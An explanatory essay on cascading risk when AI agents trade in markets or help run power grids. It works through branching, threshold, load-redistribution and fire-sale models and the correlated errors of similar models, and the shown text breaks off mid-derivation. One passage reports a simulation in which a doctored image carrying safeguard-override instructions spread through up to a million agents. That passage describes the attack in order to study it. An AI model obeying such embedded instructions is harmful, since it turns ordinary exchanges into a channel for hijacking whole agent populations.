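# Cascading risk when AI acts in markets and power grids rather than in bounded environments

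## How a bounded environment differs from an interacting system

Cascading risk is the risk that one failure sets off a chain of others, causing far more damage than the first could have done alone. Engineers study it in power grids, and economists study it in banking and securities markets. It now concerns artificial intelligence too, because AI systems have begun to act where other programs, devices and people respond to them. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that groups of AI agents already trade million-dollar assets, and they expect such groups to help manage energy and other infrastructure in the future. Developers still test most of these systems in isolation.

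A trading agent is a program that decides by itself when to buy and sell. If one running on recorded prices misreads a company's quarterly report and sells 200 shares it should have kept, the mistake costs only what the shares gain afterwards. The next recorded price is the same however many shares the agent sells. In a live market, the same sale uses up some of the standing offers to buy the share, so the price drops a little and other traders see the drop. A fund may then lower its estimate of the company's value, and a program instructed to sell below a certain price may sell, which lowers the price again.

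The file of recorded prices is a bounded environment, meaning that an action's effects stay within a known limit and no outside agent adapts to them. The live market is an interacting system, in which agents or devices respond to one another, usually through a shared quantity such as a market price or the voltage and frequency in a power grid. For 200 shares, the difference will usually be too small to notice. Whether it stays small depends on how the other participants respond, which the recording does not show.

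### What recorded prices leave out

An exchange keeps an order book for each share, listing the prices at which people are ready to trade. A bid is a price at which someone will buy a stated number of shares, and an offer is a price at which someone will sell. An order to trade immediately at any price takes the highest bids or lowest offers first, then moves on to worse ones. In an example from *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019), the lowest offer is $585.94 and the five highest bids are for 18 shares at $585.33, 18 at $585.32, 150 at $585.10, 5 at $585.05 and 300 at $585.01. Selling 200 shares immediately uses up the first four bids and nine shares of the fifth. The seller gets about $585.14 a share on average, and the highest bid falls by 32 cents. A crude test on past data would assume that all 200 shares sold at the midpoint between the highest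 bid and the lowest offer, about $585.64, and that the sale left the order book unchanged.

A share is liquid when people can trade a lot of it without moving the price much. Much of this liquidity comes from market makers, traders who post both bids and offers, earn the spread between them, and can usually withdraw when trading becomes dangerous. At any one moment, the orders on display in stock markets amount to around 1% of a day's trading, according to *Crossover from Linear to Square-Root Market Impact* (Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues, 2018). A large order can therefore go through only if other traders keep placing new bids or offers.

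Balch and colleagues compared the two settings. In the bounded version, a program replayed the orders that traders had placed in one share during an hour of a real day, and a test trader bought twice the number of shares on offer at the best price. Across 100 such purchases, the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path, as expected, because the later orders came from people who had never seen the purchase. The interacting version used 100 simple simulated traders, who chose at random whether to buy or sell but set their prices by an estimate of the share's value and by what they already held. The researchers ran each simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with the large order and once without, so that any difference between the runs came from that order. The price settled at a new level, because the traders who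 had filled the order now held different amounts and valued further shares differently, and some accepted the new prices in the order book.

The comparison is loose because the two versions used different order sizes and different clocks, and traders who act at random don't represent real ones well. The result also can't be checked against reality because, as Balch and colleagues point out, nobody can run a real market twice, with and without an order. They note, however, that a lasting effect agrees better with existing models of how large orders move prices.

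Tests of LLM agents, programs in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions, still usually rely on recorded or generated prices. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (Xue, 2026) observes that many such tests assume every order fills completely at the closing price. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of LLM traders. Trading costs were relevant to 14 of them, of which seven accounted for those costs partially and seven not at all. *Inside the Trading Loop* (2026) compared a replayed strategy with a real account and found the replay ahead by 25.8 percentage points. Part of that gap came from unfilled orders and leftover holdings, so the figure does not measure how other traders responded, but it does show that a recording can mislead for other reasons too.

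### Fixed rules and adapting agents

The theory behind most of these agents makes the same simplification. Reinforcement learning, training in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, normally treats its setting as a Markov decision process. There is one agent, and a fixed rule gives the probability of the next state s′ from the present state s and the agent's action a:

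P(s′ | s, a)

Once the state and the action are known, nothing else matters, and the rule on the last day of training is the rule on the first. A stochastic game has n agents, and the next state depends on what all of them do:

P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

This rule may also be fixed. But each agent chooses only its own action, so the rule it experiences depends on the other agents' policies, meaning how they choose actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that these policies often change, which changes each agent's setting even when the underlying rule stays the same. Suppose a rival program sells after one price fall in ten while an agent is in training, and later learns to sell after every fall. The agent can then take the same action in the same state and get a quite different result.

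Engineers often treat the other agents in a system as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this is exact if the other agents keep their policies fixed, and fails if they are learning at the same time. Using recorded prices is more restrictive than assuming fixed policies, because a trader with a fixed policy still responds to a falling price by selling, whereas a recording fixes the sales themselves.

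Agents can cause a cascade without learning. The devices that disconnect overloaded power lines follow fixed settings, so a single controller facing them is in a Markov decision process. Even so, one disconnection can cause the next. A tester who put every device and its setting into a simulator could in principle find the dangerous sequence. If the other agents learn, however, their behavior changes, and even a simulator that was perfect when built becomes outdated.

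An agent can also change its setting just by acting on its own forecasts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalized cases where a prediction influences the outcome in *Performative Prediction*. In their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) use the common example of a navigation service. The service names the fastest way home from a concert, and enough drivers take it that the road jams and the forecast becomes wrong. A forecast can also make itself come true, as when predicting a price fall brings about the fall.

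The formal device is a map D. If θ stands for the settings of a model, D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once someone puts that model to use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, present the standard measure of how strongly the data respond, a number ε for which

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖

holds for any two models θ and θ′, where W is a distance between distributions. If ε = 0, the data are the same whichever model is in use, and the problem is the ordinary one of fitting a model to a world that stays put.

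Whether repeated forecasts settle depends on the size of ε. Suppose bad news alone would lower a share price by 1%, and each percentage point of forecast fall causes enough selling to add half a point (ε = 0.5). A forecaster who announces 1% sees a fall of 1.5%, then revises the forecast to 1.5% and sees 1.75%. Further revisions approach 2%, the only forecast that comes true. If each forecast point added 1.2 points instead (ε = 1.2), the falls would be 2.2%, 3.64%, 5.37% and so on, without settling. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that repeated retraining converges if ε is smaller than γ/β, where γ measures how sharply the model's error curves upwards around its best setting and β measures how strongly the slope of the error shifts with the data. For a forecaster who minimises squared error, that ratio is 1, so the theorem guarantees convergence at 0.5 but not at 1.2.

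The 2% forecast is perfectly accurate, but publishing it caused half of the fall, which a test of accuracy alone would miss. The framework is also limited, because it combines everyone's response into the single map D and so can show that the data changed but not the steps in between. The basic version also has no memory, since, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, the world responds to each model as if it were the first.

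### How far one action reaches

An environment can be more or less bounded, since ε can take any value from zero upwards. The usual defence of testing on recorded orders relies on this. *Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (2022) argues that a replay should be accurate if an agent's orders are small enough to leave later orders almost unchanged.

 

*Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* also explains that researchers accept the compromise because simulators with reacting traders are notoriously hard to calibrate, so their realism is open to doubt. Xue's figures suggest that the assumption does little harm for one modest account. In a synthetic market, an agent with $100,000 moved the price by well under a hundredth of a percent, but simple non-AI strategies with $30 million hit the limit on their share of trading in 33 to 95% of their trades.

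How much an order moves the price, its price impact, follows a fairly regular pattern known as the square-root law:

impact = Y × σ × √(Q / V)

Here Q is the size of the order, V is the share's total trading volume that day, σ is its daily volatility (roughly the size of a typical day's price move) and Y is a number near 1. Suppose Y = 1 and σ = 2%. An agent that trades 0.001% of the day's volume moves the price by 2% × √0.00001, or about 0.006%, which is less than a cent on a $100 share. If 10,000 agents place that same order together, they trade 10% of the day's volume and move the price by 2% × √0.1, or about 0.63%. Testing any one of these agents alone would have shown only the 0.006% move.

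There is good evidence for adding the orders up like this. Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2018), in *Co-impact*, studied large orders by American institutional investors and found that prices respond chiefly to the net total of the orders under way, regardless of who placed them. *Order flow and price formation* (2021), a review, reports the same square-root pattern for that total. Measuring one trader at a time can also mislead. In the *Co-impact* data, the average price move that accompanies an order does not shrink towards zero as the order does, because other investors tend to be trading in the same direction.

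The data supporting the square-root law are unusually complete. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, examined every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. Under the law, the exponent should be 0.5. The average across 2,299 stock records was 0.489, or 0.500 after a correction for small-sample bias. The average Y was 0.842, so setting Y to 1 is reasonable.

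The square-root rule is least certain for very small orders. In about eight million American orders, Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues found that it held only between roughly 0.1% and 10% of daily volume. Below that range, impact was proportional to order size. If so, the lone agent above would move the price by closer to 0.0006% than 0.006%, and the crowd would move it a thousand times as far as one member does, rather than a hundred. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), which also used Tokyo data, found that the rule holds even for the small orders into which traders split a large one. The lone agent's figure is therefore uncertain by a factor of about ten. The crowd's figure is more reliable, but its 10% of daily volume is at the upper limit of the range, and an average over ordinary trading does not show how far prices would move on a day when market makers withdraw.

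In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. They call it permeable to the extent that events inside can affect the outside economy and the reverse. In the most permeable case, AI agents simply take part in the human economy, while a fully sealed sandbox "would be useless", they write, because the agents could buy and sell nothing that anyone outside wants. They suggest partial insulation instead, for example a separate currency for agents, and cite the 2010 flash crash as a warning of what could spill over. *Virtual Agent Economies* is a design proposal and does not measure permeability. Its most important observation is that permeability is a collective property, which no single participant controls. This fits the arithmetic above, since a developer can keep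 its agent's orders small but cannot control how many other agents will place the same ones.

### Cascades and common shocks

In a power grid, frequency and voltage carry the effects of one participant's actions to others, as prices do in a market. A grid itself stores very little energy, so generation must always match consumption plus line losses. When generation falls short, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops below its standard value (50 cycles a second in Europe, 60 in North America) across the whole connected system. When there is too much generation, the frequency rises. Voltage changes are more local, so a short circuit on one line lowers voltage mainly nearby. Protective devices monitor frequency, voltage and current, and disconnect a line, a generator or a user when a reading passes a set limit. This protects the equipment from damage but shifts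 power to the remaining lines, and if one of those is now overloaded, its own protection disconnects it too.

This last sequence is a cascade, in which the response to one event causes further events. In a common shock, one event moves many agents at once, without any of them reacting to the others. This happens when a dip in voltage makes many data centres switch to their own backup power in the same second, as in the load losses in Virginia, because each data centre responds directly to the dip. The 10,000 agents above also undergo a common shock if they all misread the same report. Their 0.63% starts a cascade if it then triggers sales by programs that never saw the report.

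A record of events may not show whether a cascade or a common shock occurred, because one can lead to the other and both involve many failures close together. The two differ in what would have happened if one participant had not acted. In a cascade, the events that depended on that participant would not have occurred, whereas in a common shock the others would have acted exactly as they did, so restraining one participant would achieve almost nothing.

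In discussing networks, Hammond and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between errors that spread from agent to agent and failures that coincide because many agents run on the same few underlying models. When many agents rely on the same model, data or rule, this is called monoculture. To study how errors spread, they ran a small experiment in which the language model GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, each time from the previous version, and answered factual questions about the text after each round. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Some of that loss may be harmless, since a humorous version for teenagers can omit a fact without falsifying it. The experiment also followed each article through a single chain of rewrites, with no branching. Hammond and colleagues also report a simulation by other researchers in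 which agents passed on one doctored image in routine exchanges. The image carried instructions that override a model's safeguards, and the number of steps it needed to reach the whole population grew only with the logarithm of the population's size, up to a million agents.

Evidence on interacting AI is more limited for power grids. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) warn that a mistake in a grid run by many AI systems could cause a widespread blackout, but they constructed scenarios and did not observe such an event.

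Testing agents one at a time misses both kinds of failure. A cascade cannot appear in such a test because no other agent is present to respond. Hammond and colleagues write that a system in a network can work as intended locally and still contribute to serious harm globally. Their example is power grids, where the lines most likely to bring down the network are not necessarily the largest or the most heavily loaded, so inspecting each line by itself would not find them.

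One agent's error rate gives no information about the risk of a common shock, in which many agents err at the same time. Suppose each of the 10,000 agents misreads one report in a thousand and then sells 0.001% of the day's volume. If their mistakes are independent, about ten agents misread any given report, and together they move the price by about 0.02%. If they all run on the same model and fail on the same reports, they all misread one report in a thousand, which moves the price by 0.63%, and make no errors on the other 999. A test of any single agent finds one error in a thousand in both cases. A careful tester might find the report that causes the error and correct the fault, but the test would still not show how many other agents share it.

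Hammond and colleagues therefore call for tests of many agents together, including large simulations. They see the main difficulty as making the simulated agents behave enough like real ones while keeping the simulation simple enough to analyse. Running a large population of the most advanced models would cost too much, so they suggest training smaller models to stand in for them within a narrow domain.

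## Mathematical models of how one action spreads

Mathematical models simplify agents much further than simulations do, often to one or two numbers each, which allows exact results about how far a cascade can grow. Most of the theory uses four mechanisms. In a branching process, each event causes a random number of others. In a threshold model, an agent acts once enough of its contacts have acted. Load-redistribution models track the load that a failed component shifts to the others, and fire-sale models track forced selling by investors who have borrowed. Researchers built these models for earthquakes, fads, power lines and hedge funds. The formulas depend only on how agents respond, so they apply equally to AI agents, but researchers still have to measure those responses.

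### Branching processes

A branching process starts with one event, which causes a random number of further events, each of which does the same. The propagation ratio, r, is the average number that one event causes directly. If each forced sale causes half a sale on average, the original sale leads to 0.5 others directly, 0.25 at the next step, and so on. The average total, including the original event, is

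1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004), in *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure*, applied this model to power grids, where an event is usually the disconnection of a line or other component. If one failure has a small, independent chance of bringing down each of many other components, the number it brings down follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare events.

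The spread of total sizes follows from a short argument. The total M is the original event plus K smaller cascades, one for each event it caused, and each of these has the same distribution as M. The variance of M therefore has two parts. The varying sizes of the smaller cascades contribute r × Var(M), and the randomness of K contributes r / (1 − r)², because a Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean. Solving Var(M) = r × Var(M) + r / (1 − r)² gives

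Var(M) = r / (1 − r)³

The probability of exactly n events, known as the Borel distribution, is (rn)ⁿ⁻¹ e⁻ʳⁿ / n!. These formulas give the following values:

| r | Mean size | Standard deviation | Chance of stopping at the original event | Chance of reaching 100 events | Chance of reaching 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 61% | below one in ten billion | practically zero |
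| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 41% | 1.7% | 0.001% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 995 | 37% | 7.1% | 1.7% |

At r = 0.99, about half of all cascades end after one or two events, although the mean is 100 events. A few very large cascades account for most of that mean. In a sample of ten cascades, there is a nearly even chance that none reaches 100 events.

Sizes become so uneven because chance bursts last longer as r approaches 1. At r = 0.5, the number of new events halves at each step on average, so a burst soon fades. At r = 0.99, halving takes 69 steps. If ten events happen to cause fourteen, the cascade continues from fourteen and has many steps in which another such burst can occur. At exactly r = 1, the probability of a total of n events is proportional to n^(−3/2) for large n, so a cascade ten times as large is only about 32 times as rare. Dobson and colleagues note that this exponent is the same for almost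 any distribution of direct consequences. When r is below 1, the power law holds only up to a cutoff, beyond which large cascades become exponentially rare. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (2020) describes how the cutoff grows without limit as r nears 1. If the number of direct consequences follows a Poisson distribution, the cutoff is roughly 2 / (1 − r)², or 200 events at r = 0.9 and 20,000 at r = 0.99.

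If damage is proportional to size, then at r = 1 the expected damage from cascades of size n falls only as 1/√n. If damage grows faster than the 1.5th power of size, the largest cascades contribute more to expected damage than small ones, despite being rarer. Above r = 1, a cascade in an infinite system may never stop. Dobson and colleagues adapted the formulas to a system of 1,000 components, with an initial disturbance that caused r failures on average. The probability that the whole system failed was 2.5% at r = 1 and about 80% at r = 2.

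In their model, r = n × p, where n is the number of components and p is the chance that one failure brings down any particular other component. Ten components with a 9% chance each give r = 0.9, and so do 1,000 components with a 0.09% chance each. Testing pairs of components would quickly reveal the danger in the small system but would hardly ever reveal it in the large one. Dobson and colleagues speculated that controlling a power system over an internet could add many interactions that each rarely spread a failure but together make cascades more likely.

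A branching process assumes that each failure has its own separate consequences, and this is the assumption most likely to fail. In a grid, several failures can together overload a line that would have survived any one of them. Dobson and colleagues compared the branching process with a model in which every failure adds a little load to all the remaining components. The two models agreed well on small and medium cascades but poorly on total collapse. At r = 1, the chance that all 1,000 components failed was 0.3% in the load model, about an eighth of the branching figure. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) acknowledges that the branching process represents none of the physics. Once validated, however, the process can predict total numbers of outages from fairly little data.

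A branching process counts events without dating them. The Hawkes process, which Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971, adds the timing. Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, review its uses, from earthquake aftershocks to stock-market trades. In the most common version, the rate of events at time t is

rate(t) = b + Σ a × e^(−c(t − tᵢ))

where b is the background rate of events that arrive from outside, and the sum runs over all earlier events, at times tᵢ. Each event raises the rate by a, and the increase then fades at speed c. Over time one event causes a/c others on average, so r = a/c, and the long-run rate is b / (1 − r). Suppose outside news causes one sale a minute, each sale raises the rate by 1.8 a minute, and the increase fades at a speed of 2 per minute. Then r = 0.9 and the market settles at ten sales a minute, of which nine are responses to other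 sales. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) gives the general rule that, with a constant background and r below 1, r equals the share of events that earlier events caused.

The average delay between an event and a direct response is 1/c, here 30 seconds. If faster agents made a and c both 100 times larger, r would still be 0.9 and uninterrupted cascades would be just as large, but the delay would fall to 0.3 seconds, leaving people less time to intervene. The model's weak point is its assumption of a constant background b. When news arrives in bursts, an analyst who relies on this assumption will mistake common shocks for cascades and overestimate r.

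### Thresholds on a network

Branching processes treat each signal separately, but an agent may wait until several others have acted. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) studied agents that each watch k contacts and act, irreversibly, once at least a fraction φ of those contacts have acted. He meant the model to describe decisions such as adopting a new technology, and failures in power networks.

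Let every agent be a fund with φ = 0.18, a value Watts used in simulations. A fund that watches four others sells after one of them sells, because 1/4 is more than 0.18. A fund that watches eight waits for two, because 1/8 is less than 0.18. One sale is enough only for funds with k ≤ 1/φ, which here means five contacts or fewer. Watts calls these agents vulnerable. A single trigger can spread widely only if the vulnerable agents form a connected cluster that extends across the network, which happens when

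Σ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ > z

Here pₖ is the share of agents with k contacts, ρₖ is the probability that such an agent is vulnerable, and z is the average number of contacts.

Dividing the left side by z turns it into a propagation ratio for the early steps. A random link leads to a fund with k contacts with probability k × pₖ / z, since funds with more contacts are at the end of more links. That fund sells with probability ρₖ, and its sale then reaches k − 1 others. If links are placed at random, the ratio is 0.5 for an average of half a contact per fund, 1.7 for four contacts and 0.34 for eight. The same sale therefore spreads through the market with an average of four contacts. It dies out with half a contact because most sales reach no other fund, and with eight because most funds don't sell in response to a single sale.

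Cascades behave differently at the two edges of this range. In simulations with 1,000 agents and an average of 1.05 contacts, cascade sizes followed the same 3/2 power law as a branching process at r = 1. At 6.14 contacts, near the upper edge, 999 of 1,000 random triggers caused only small cascades, and one caused a cascade that spread through the whole network. Once the vulnerable cluster had acted, the more cautious agents had several active contacts each, so they acted too. An estimate of r based on the 999 small cascades would not have shown that a large one was possible. Watts points out that such a system looks just like a very stable one until the large cascade happens.

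Diversity among agents can raise or lower the risk of cascades, depending on what varies. More varied thresholds, with the same average, made large cascades possible in more networks, because agents with low thresholds can be well connected. When the number of contacts varied more, random triggers were less likely to start cascades, because the most easily moved agents had few contacts to pass the signal to. However, a highly connected agent was then far more likely than an average one to trigger a cascade.

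Watts's condition assumes a very small trigger. Consider a large random network in which every fund watches exactly eight others and sells once two of them have sold. If a random 1% of funds sell at once, about 1.5% have sold by the end. If 10% sell at once, so many funds have two selling contacts that practically all end up selling. A common shock can therefore start a cascade in a network where no single fund could, which matters if many funds run on the same model. The condition also assumes fixed links, but agents may stop watching one another. *Threshold Cascade Dynamics in Coevolving Networks* uses the fixed network only as a benchmark for networks that change.

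### Overloaded lines

When a component of a power grid fails, other components have to carry its load. Suppose three electrically identical lines carry 300 megawatts from a power station to a town, 100 on each. Line B can carry up to 140 megawatts and line C up to 200. A storm brings down line A, so B and C now carry 150 each. This exceeds B's limit, and its protective device disconnects it. All 300 megawatts then flow through C, which disconnects as well, and the town loses power. If B could have carried ten megawatts more, the town would have kept its supply.

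Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, extended this idea to networks with thousands of nodes. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of power or information along the shortest path between them. The load L of a node is the number of shortest paths through it, and its capacity is

C = (1 + α) × L

where α is the spare capacity, so that α = 0.2 allows 20% more than the normal load. After removing one node, the researchers recalculated all the shortest paths, removed every node whose load now exceeded its capacity, and repeated these steps until no node was overloaded.

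Most nodes carry little load, so removing one at random usually did little damage. In artificial networks of about 5,000 nodes with very unequal numbers of links, however, removing one of the busiest nodes shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others at α = 0.2. Networks in which every node had three links survived the same attack even at α = 0.05. On a map of the western United States grid, with 4,941 nodes, removing one heavily loaded node left less than half of the network connected, even when every node could carry twice its normal load.

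*Stochastic Load-Redistribution Model for Cascading Failure Propagation* (2009) approximates load redistribution in a very large system as a branching process in which the expected number of failures a component directly causes depends on its load when it fails. If a lightly loaded component causes 0.1 further failures on average, the chance that it causes none is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. For a heavily loaded component that causes two on average, the chance is about 14%, a difference that is lost when a single average r is used for all components.

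The assumption that power takes the shortest path is the most open to criticism, because power divides among all available paths according to Ohm's and Kirchhoff's laws. More flows where the reactance, a line's opposition to alternating current, is lower. Lines B and C run from the same station to the same town, but if C had twice the reactance of B, then after the loss of line A, B would carry 200 megawatts and C 100.

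Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, raised this objection to models that use only the pattern of connections. Many such models move a failed node's load to its nearest neighbours, whereas real power may reroute through distant parts of the grid and leave a neighbour with no flow. Motter and Lai's model does not share this flaw, because its shortest paths can change anywhere in the network. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) used a version of their model in which links fail and found overloads far from the original fault, although electricity does not follow the model's shortest paths.

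Hines and colleagues replaced these routing rules with the "DC power-flow" equations, a standard linear approximation of how power flows:

Pᵢ = Σⱼ (θᵢ − θⱼ) / Xᵢⱼ

Pᵢ is generation minus consumption at node i, θ is the phase angle of the voltage at each node, and Xᵢⱼ is the reactance of the line between nodes i and j. All the equations have to hold at once, so losing one line can change the flow on every other. In the simulation, protective devices disconnected lines that stayed overloaded for several seconds, or sooner if the overload was larger. The program then solved the equations again. If the grid split, the program tried to balance supply and demand in each part, first by adjusting or shutting down generators and then by cutting off customers. The size of the blackout was the total demand cut off.

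The researchers ran this model on 40 areas of the eastern North American grid and on a standard test network. Removing the ten busiest nodes caused an average blackout of 72%, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten least busy. These results contradicted an earlier topological study, which had concluded that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could cause disproportionately large failures and had attracted attention from government and the press. However, the two studies measured load differently. The topological measures and blackout sizes showed similar trends when averaged over many simulations, but they often disagreed in individual simulations. The correlation between blackout size and the average share of generators that nodes could no longer reach was only 0.477, and some disturbances that cut off less than 10% of these connections still caused very large blackouts.

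A map of connections may therefore be good enough to compare grids roughly, but a poor guide to which substation needs protection. The physical model is only a better approximation, though. Hines and colleagues compared the two kinds of model but had no real blackouts to test either against, and their equations leave out the movement of generators and much of what operators do. Some modellers have since kept the simple network but changed what a link means. In an influence graph, a link joins two lines if an outage of one tends to follow an outage of the other, however far apart they are. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (2015) argues that outages that seem to jump across the map move between neighbours on this graph.

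### Networks that depend on each other

A power station needs a communication network for its controls, and the communication network needs electricity. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) modelled two random networks in which each node depends on one partner in the other. They removed a randomly chosen share of the nodes in one network, together with their partners. Any node that had lost its connection to the largest remaining cluster then failed, and so did its partner. These failures could break up the other network and cause more nodes to fail there, which could in turn cause further failures in the first network.

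A single random network whose nodes have k links on average keeps a large connected cluster as long as more than 1/k of its nodes remain. For two interdependent networks, the threshold is 2.4554/k. If k = 4, a single network can lose up to 75% of its nodes, but the pair can lose only about 39%. The pair also fails abruptly. According to the equations, removing 38% of the nodes leaves 37% of each network working once the cascade ends. If 40% are removed, the working share falls from 60% to 53%, 43%, 39% and 36% in the first four rounds, and eventually to zero. The 2020 review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* also contrasts the gradual breakdown of an isolated network with the sudden collapse of interdependent ones.

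A few highly connected nodes protect a single network against random failures, but they made the paired networks more fragile. A highly connected node may depend on a partner with only one or two links. That partner is easily cut off, and then both fail.

The model of Buldyrev and colleagues assumes less resilience than real infrastructure often has. Each node has exactly one partner and no backup, so the model can't represent a control centre with its own generator. Nodes outside the largest cluster also stop working immediately, while the simulations of Hines and colleagues let a separated part of a grid balance itself and keep running. The thresholds of Buldyrev and colleagues are better read as a warning about the kind of failure that can occur than as a forecast for any actual system.

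### Fire sales and liquidity spirals

In markets, a loss can force an investor to sell even if other traders' sales haven't changed the investor's opinion. A fund that borrows to buy shares has to provide part of the money itself. This part is called the margin, and the lender sets it. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's slides, *Market & Funding Liquidity*, give the example of a $100 share against which a trader can borrow $90. With that $10 margin, a fund with $10 million of its own can hold $100 million of shares, a leverage of 10.

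If the price falls by 1%, the shares are worth $99 million, the debt is still $90 million, and the fund's own capital is down to $9 million. With a margin of 10%, the fund can hold only $90 million of shares, so it must sell $9 million, about 9% of what it owns. This sale lowers the price again, which causes another loss and another forced sale.

The total can be worked out in a few lines. Let A be the value of the fund's shares, L its leverage and x the first fall in price. To return to its permitted leverage, the fund must sell about (L − 1) × A × x. If each dollar sold lowers the price by a fraction κ, the next fall is f × x, where

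f = κ × (L − 1) × A

Each further round is f times the one before, so the total fall is

x + f × x + f² × x + … = x / (1 − f)

Suppose every $1 million of sales lowers the price by 0.05%. Then f = 0.0005 × 9 × 100 = 0.45, and the 1% fall becomes about 1.8%. A fund without debt has L = 1, so f = 0 and the fall stays at 1%. If two identical funds hold the same shares, f doubles to 0.9 and the formula gives 10%. That is too high, because the formula is accurate only for very small falls, and funds that keep selling have fewer shares left to sell. Calculating the sales round by round gives about 4.5%, which is still well above the 1.8% that a stress test of either fund alone would show.

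Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2009), in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, also let margins change. A lender who sees the price moving sharply may decide the shares have become riskier and raise the margin. If the margin rises from 10% to 12% after the 1% fall, the fund's remaining $9 million supports only $75 million of shares, and it must sell $24 million. They call this the margin spiral, and call the sequence that begins with losses on existing shares the loss spiral. Margins do rise in crises. In October 1987, the margin on one futures contract went from $5,000 to $15,000.

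In their model, the price change caused by each dollar of capital that traders lose is

1 / (k − l) = 1/k + l/k² + l²/k³ + …

Here k is the loss of capital that would move the price by one dollar without feedback, and l is the capital that a one-dollar move then takes from traders through losses and higher margins. Each term after the first is one more trip around the loop, so l/k corresponds to f. The two spirals together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. If losses contribute 0.45 to f and margins 0.25, a 1% fall becomes 1.8% with losses alone, 1.3% with margins alone and 3.3% with both.

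The feedback can also produce a sudden jump in price. In a numerical example, a share is worth $120 and traders have $900 of capital. Two stable prices are possible, $120 and about $94, because a low price raises margins, which prevents traders from buying enough to restore the higher price. If traders lose $150 of capital, only the low price remains possible.

The assumption most likely to fail is that lenders raise margins when the price falls. They do so in the model because they can't tell bad news from a temporary shortage of buyers. If they knew that a share selling at $110 was worth $120, they would expect the price to recover, which would make the loan safer. Lenders would then lower margins, which would help traders to buy. The loss spiral could still occur, but only if traders were near their limits, because traders with enough spare capital could absorb a small loss without selling.

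### How to tell the mechanisms apart

The right response to a cascade depends on its mechanism, because the same change can help in one system and harm in another. In a branching process, extra links raise r if each keeps the same chance of passing on a failure. In Watts's threshold model, extra links make a cascade more likely while agents have few contacts, but once they have many, each new contact reduces the influence of the others. In Motter and Lai's networks, extra links give the load more routes. Spare line capacity would stop the three-line failure but would not help a fund whose lender has raised its margin requirement, because that fund needs less debt or more capital. Longer delays help with any of these mechanisms if someone uses the time to intervene, for instance by bringing new money into a falling market.

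The sizes of past cascades are weak evidence about the mechanism, because different models can produce the same pattern of sizes. Cascade sizes follow a power law with exponent 3/2 both in a branching process at r = 1 and at the lower edge of Watts's range. A mixture of many small cascades and a few that spread through the whole system appears at the upper edge of that range and, according to *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model*, in a branching process above r = 1. Watts wrote in 2002 that there was too little data on cascade sizes to say which pattern fitted which system.

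Records of who acted, in what order and under what pressure help show which model fits a cascade. If each event causes about the same number of others early and late in the cascade, a branching process may describe it adequately. If that number rises as the cascade grows, earlier failures have probably made the remaining agents more likely to fail. A threshold explanation then predicts that agents with many contacts wait for more signals before acting, while an overload explanation predicts that power lines disconnect after their measured flow passes a limit, even if no nearby line has failed.

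In a fire sale, investors close to their borrowing limits would be expected to sell, while debt-free owners of the same shares can keep theirs. Brunnermeier and Pedersen also predict that trouble will spread to other assets held by the same traders, and that the riskiest assets, which have the highest margins, will be hit hardest. Developers of AI agents could log what each agent observed just before it acted and its borrowing limit at the time. The log would show whether an agent sold because others had sold, because its lender required it to, or because it had misread a report that no other agent's action had influenced.

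## Why errors of similar AI models do not average out

Some cascades start only if many agents act at once, as in the network where each fund watched eight others. Whether many AI agents make the same mistake at once depends on how similar they are. When many people estimate a share's value independently, their errors mostly cancel, so the average is usually better than a typical single estimate. Errors cancel less among agents that run on one language model, or on several models trained on much the same data, because whatever misleads one of them tends to mislead the rest.

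### The risk floor

Let N agents each estimate the value of a share. Each agent's error is zero on average and has variance σ². The errors of two agents have an average correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances, which average ρσ², so

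Var(average error) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As N grows, (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks towards zero, but ρσ² does not contain N and stays the same. It is the risk floor, the part of collective error that remains however many agents join. If each agent's estimate is typically off by $4, the formula gives these typical errors for the average:

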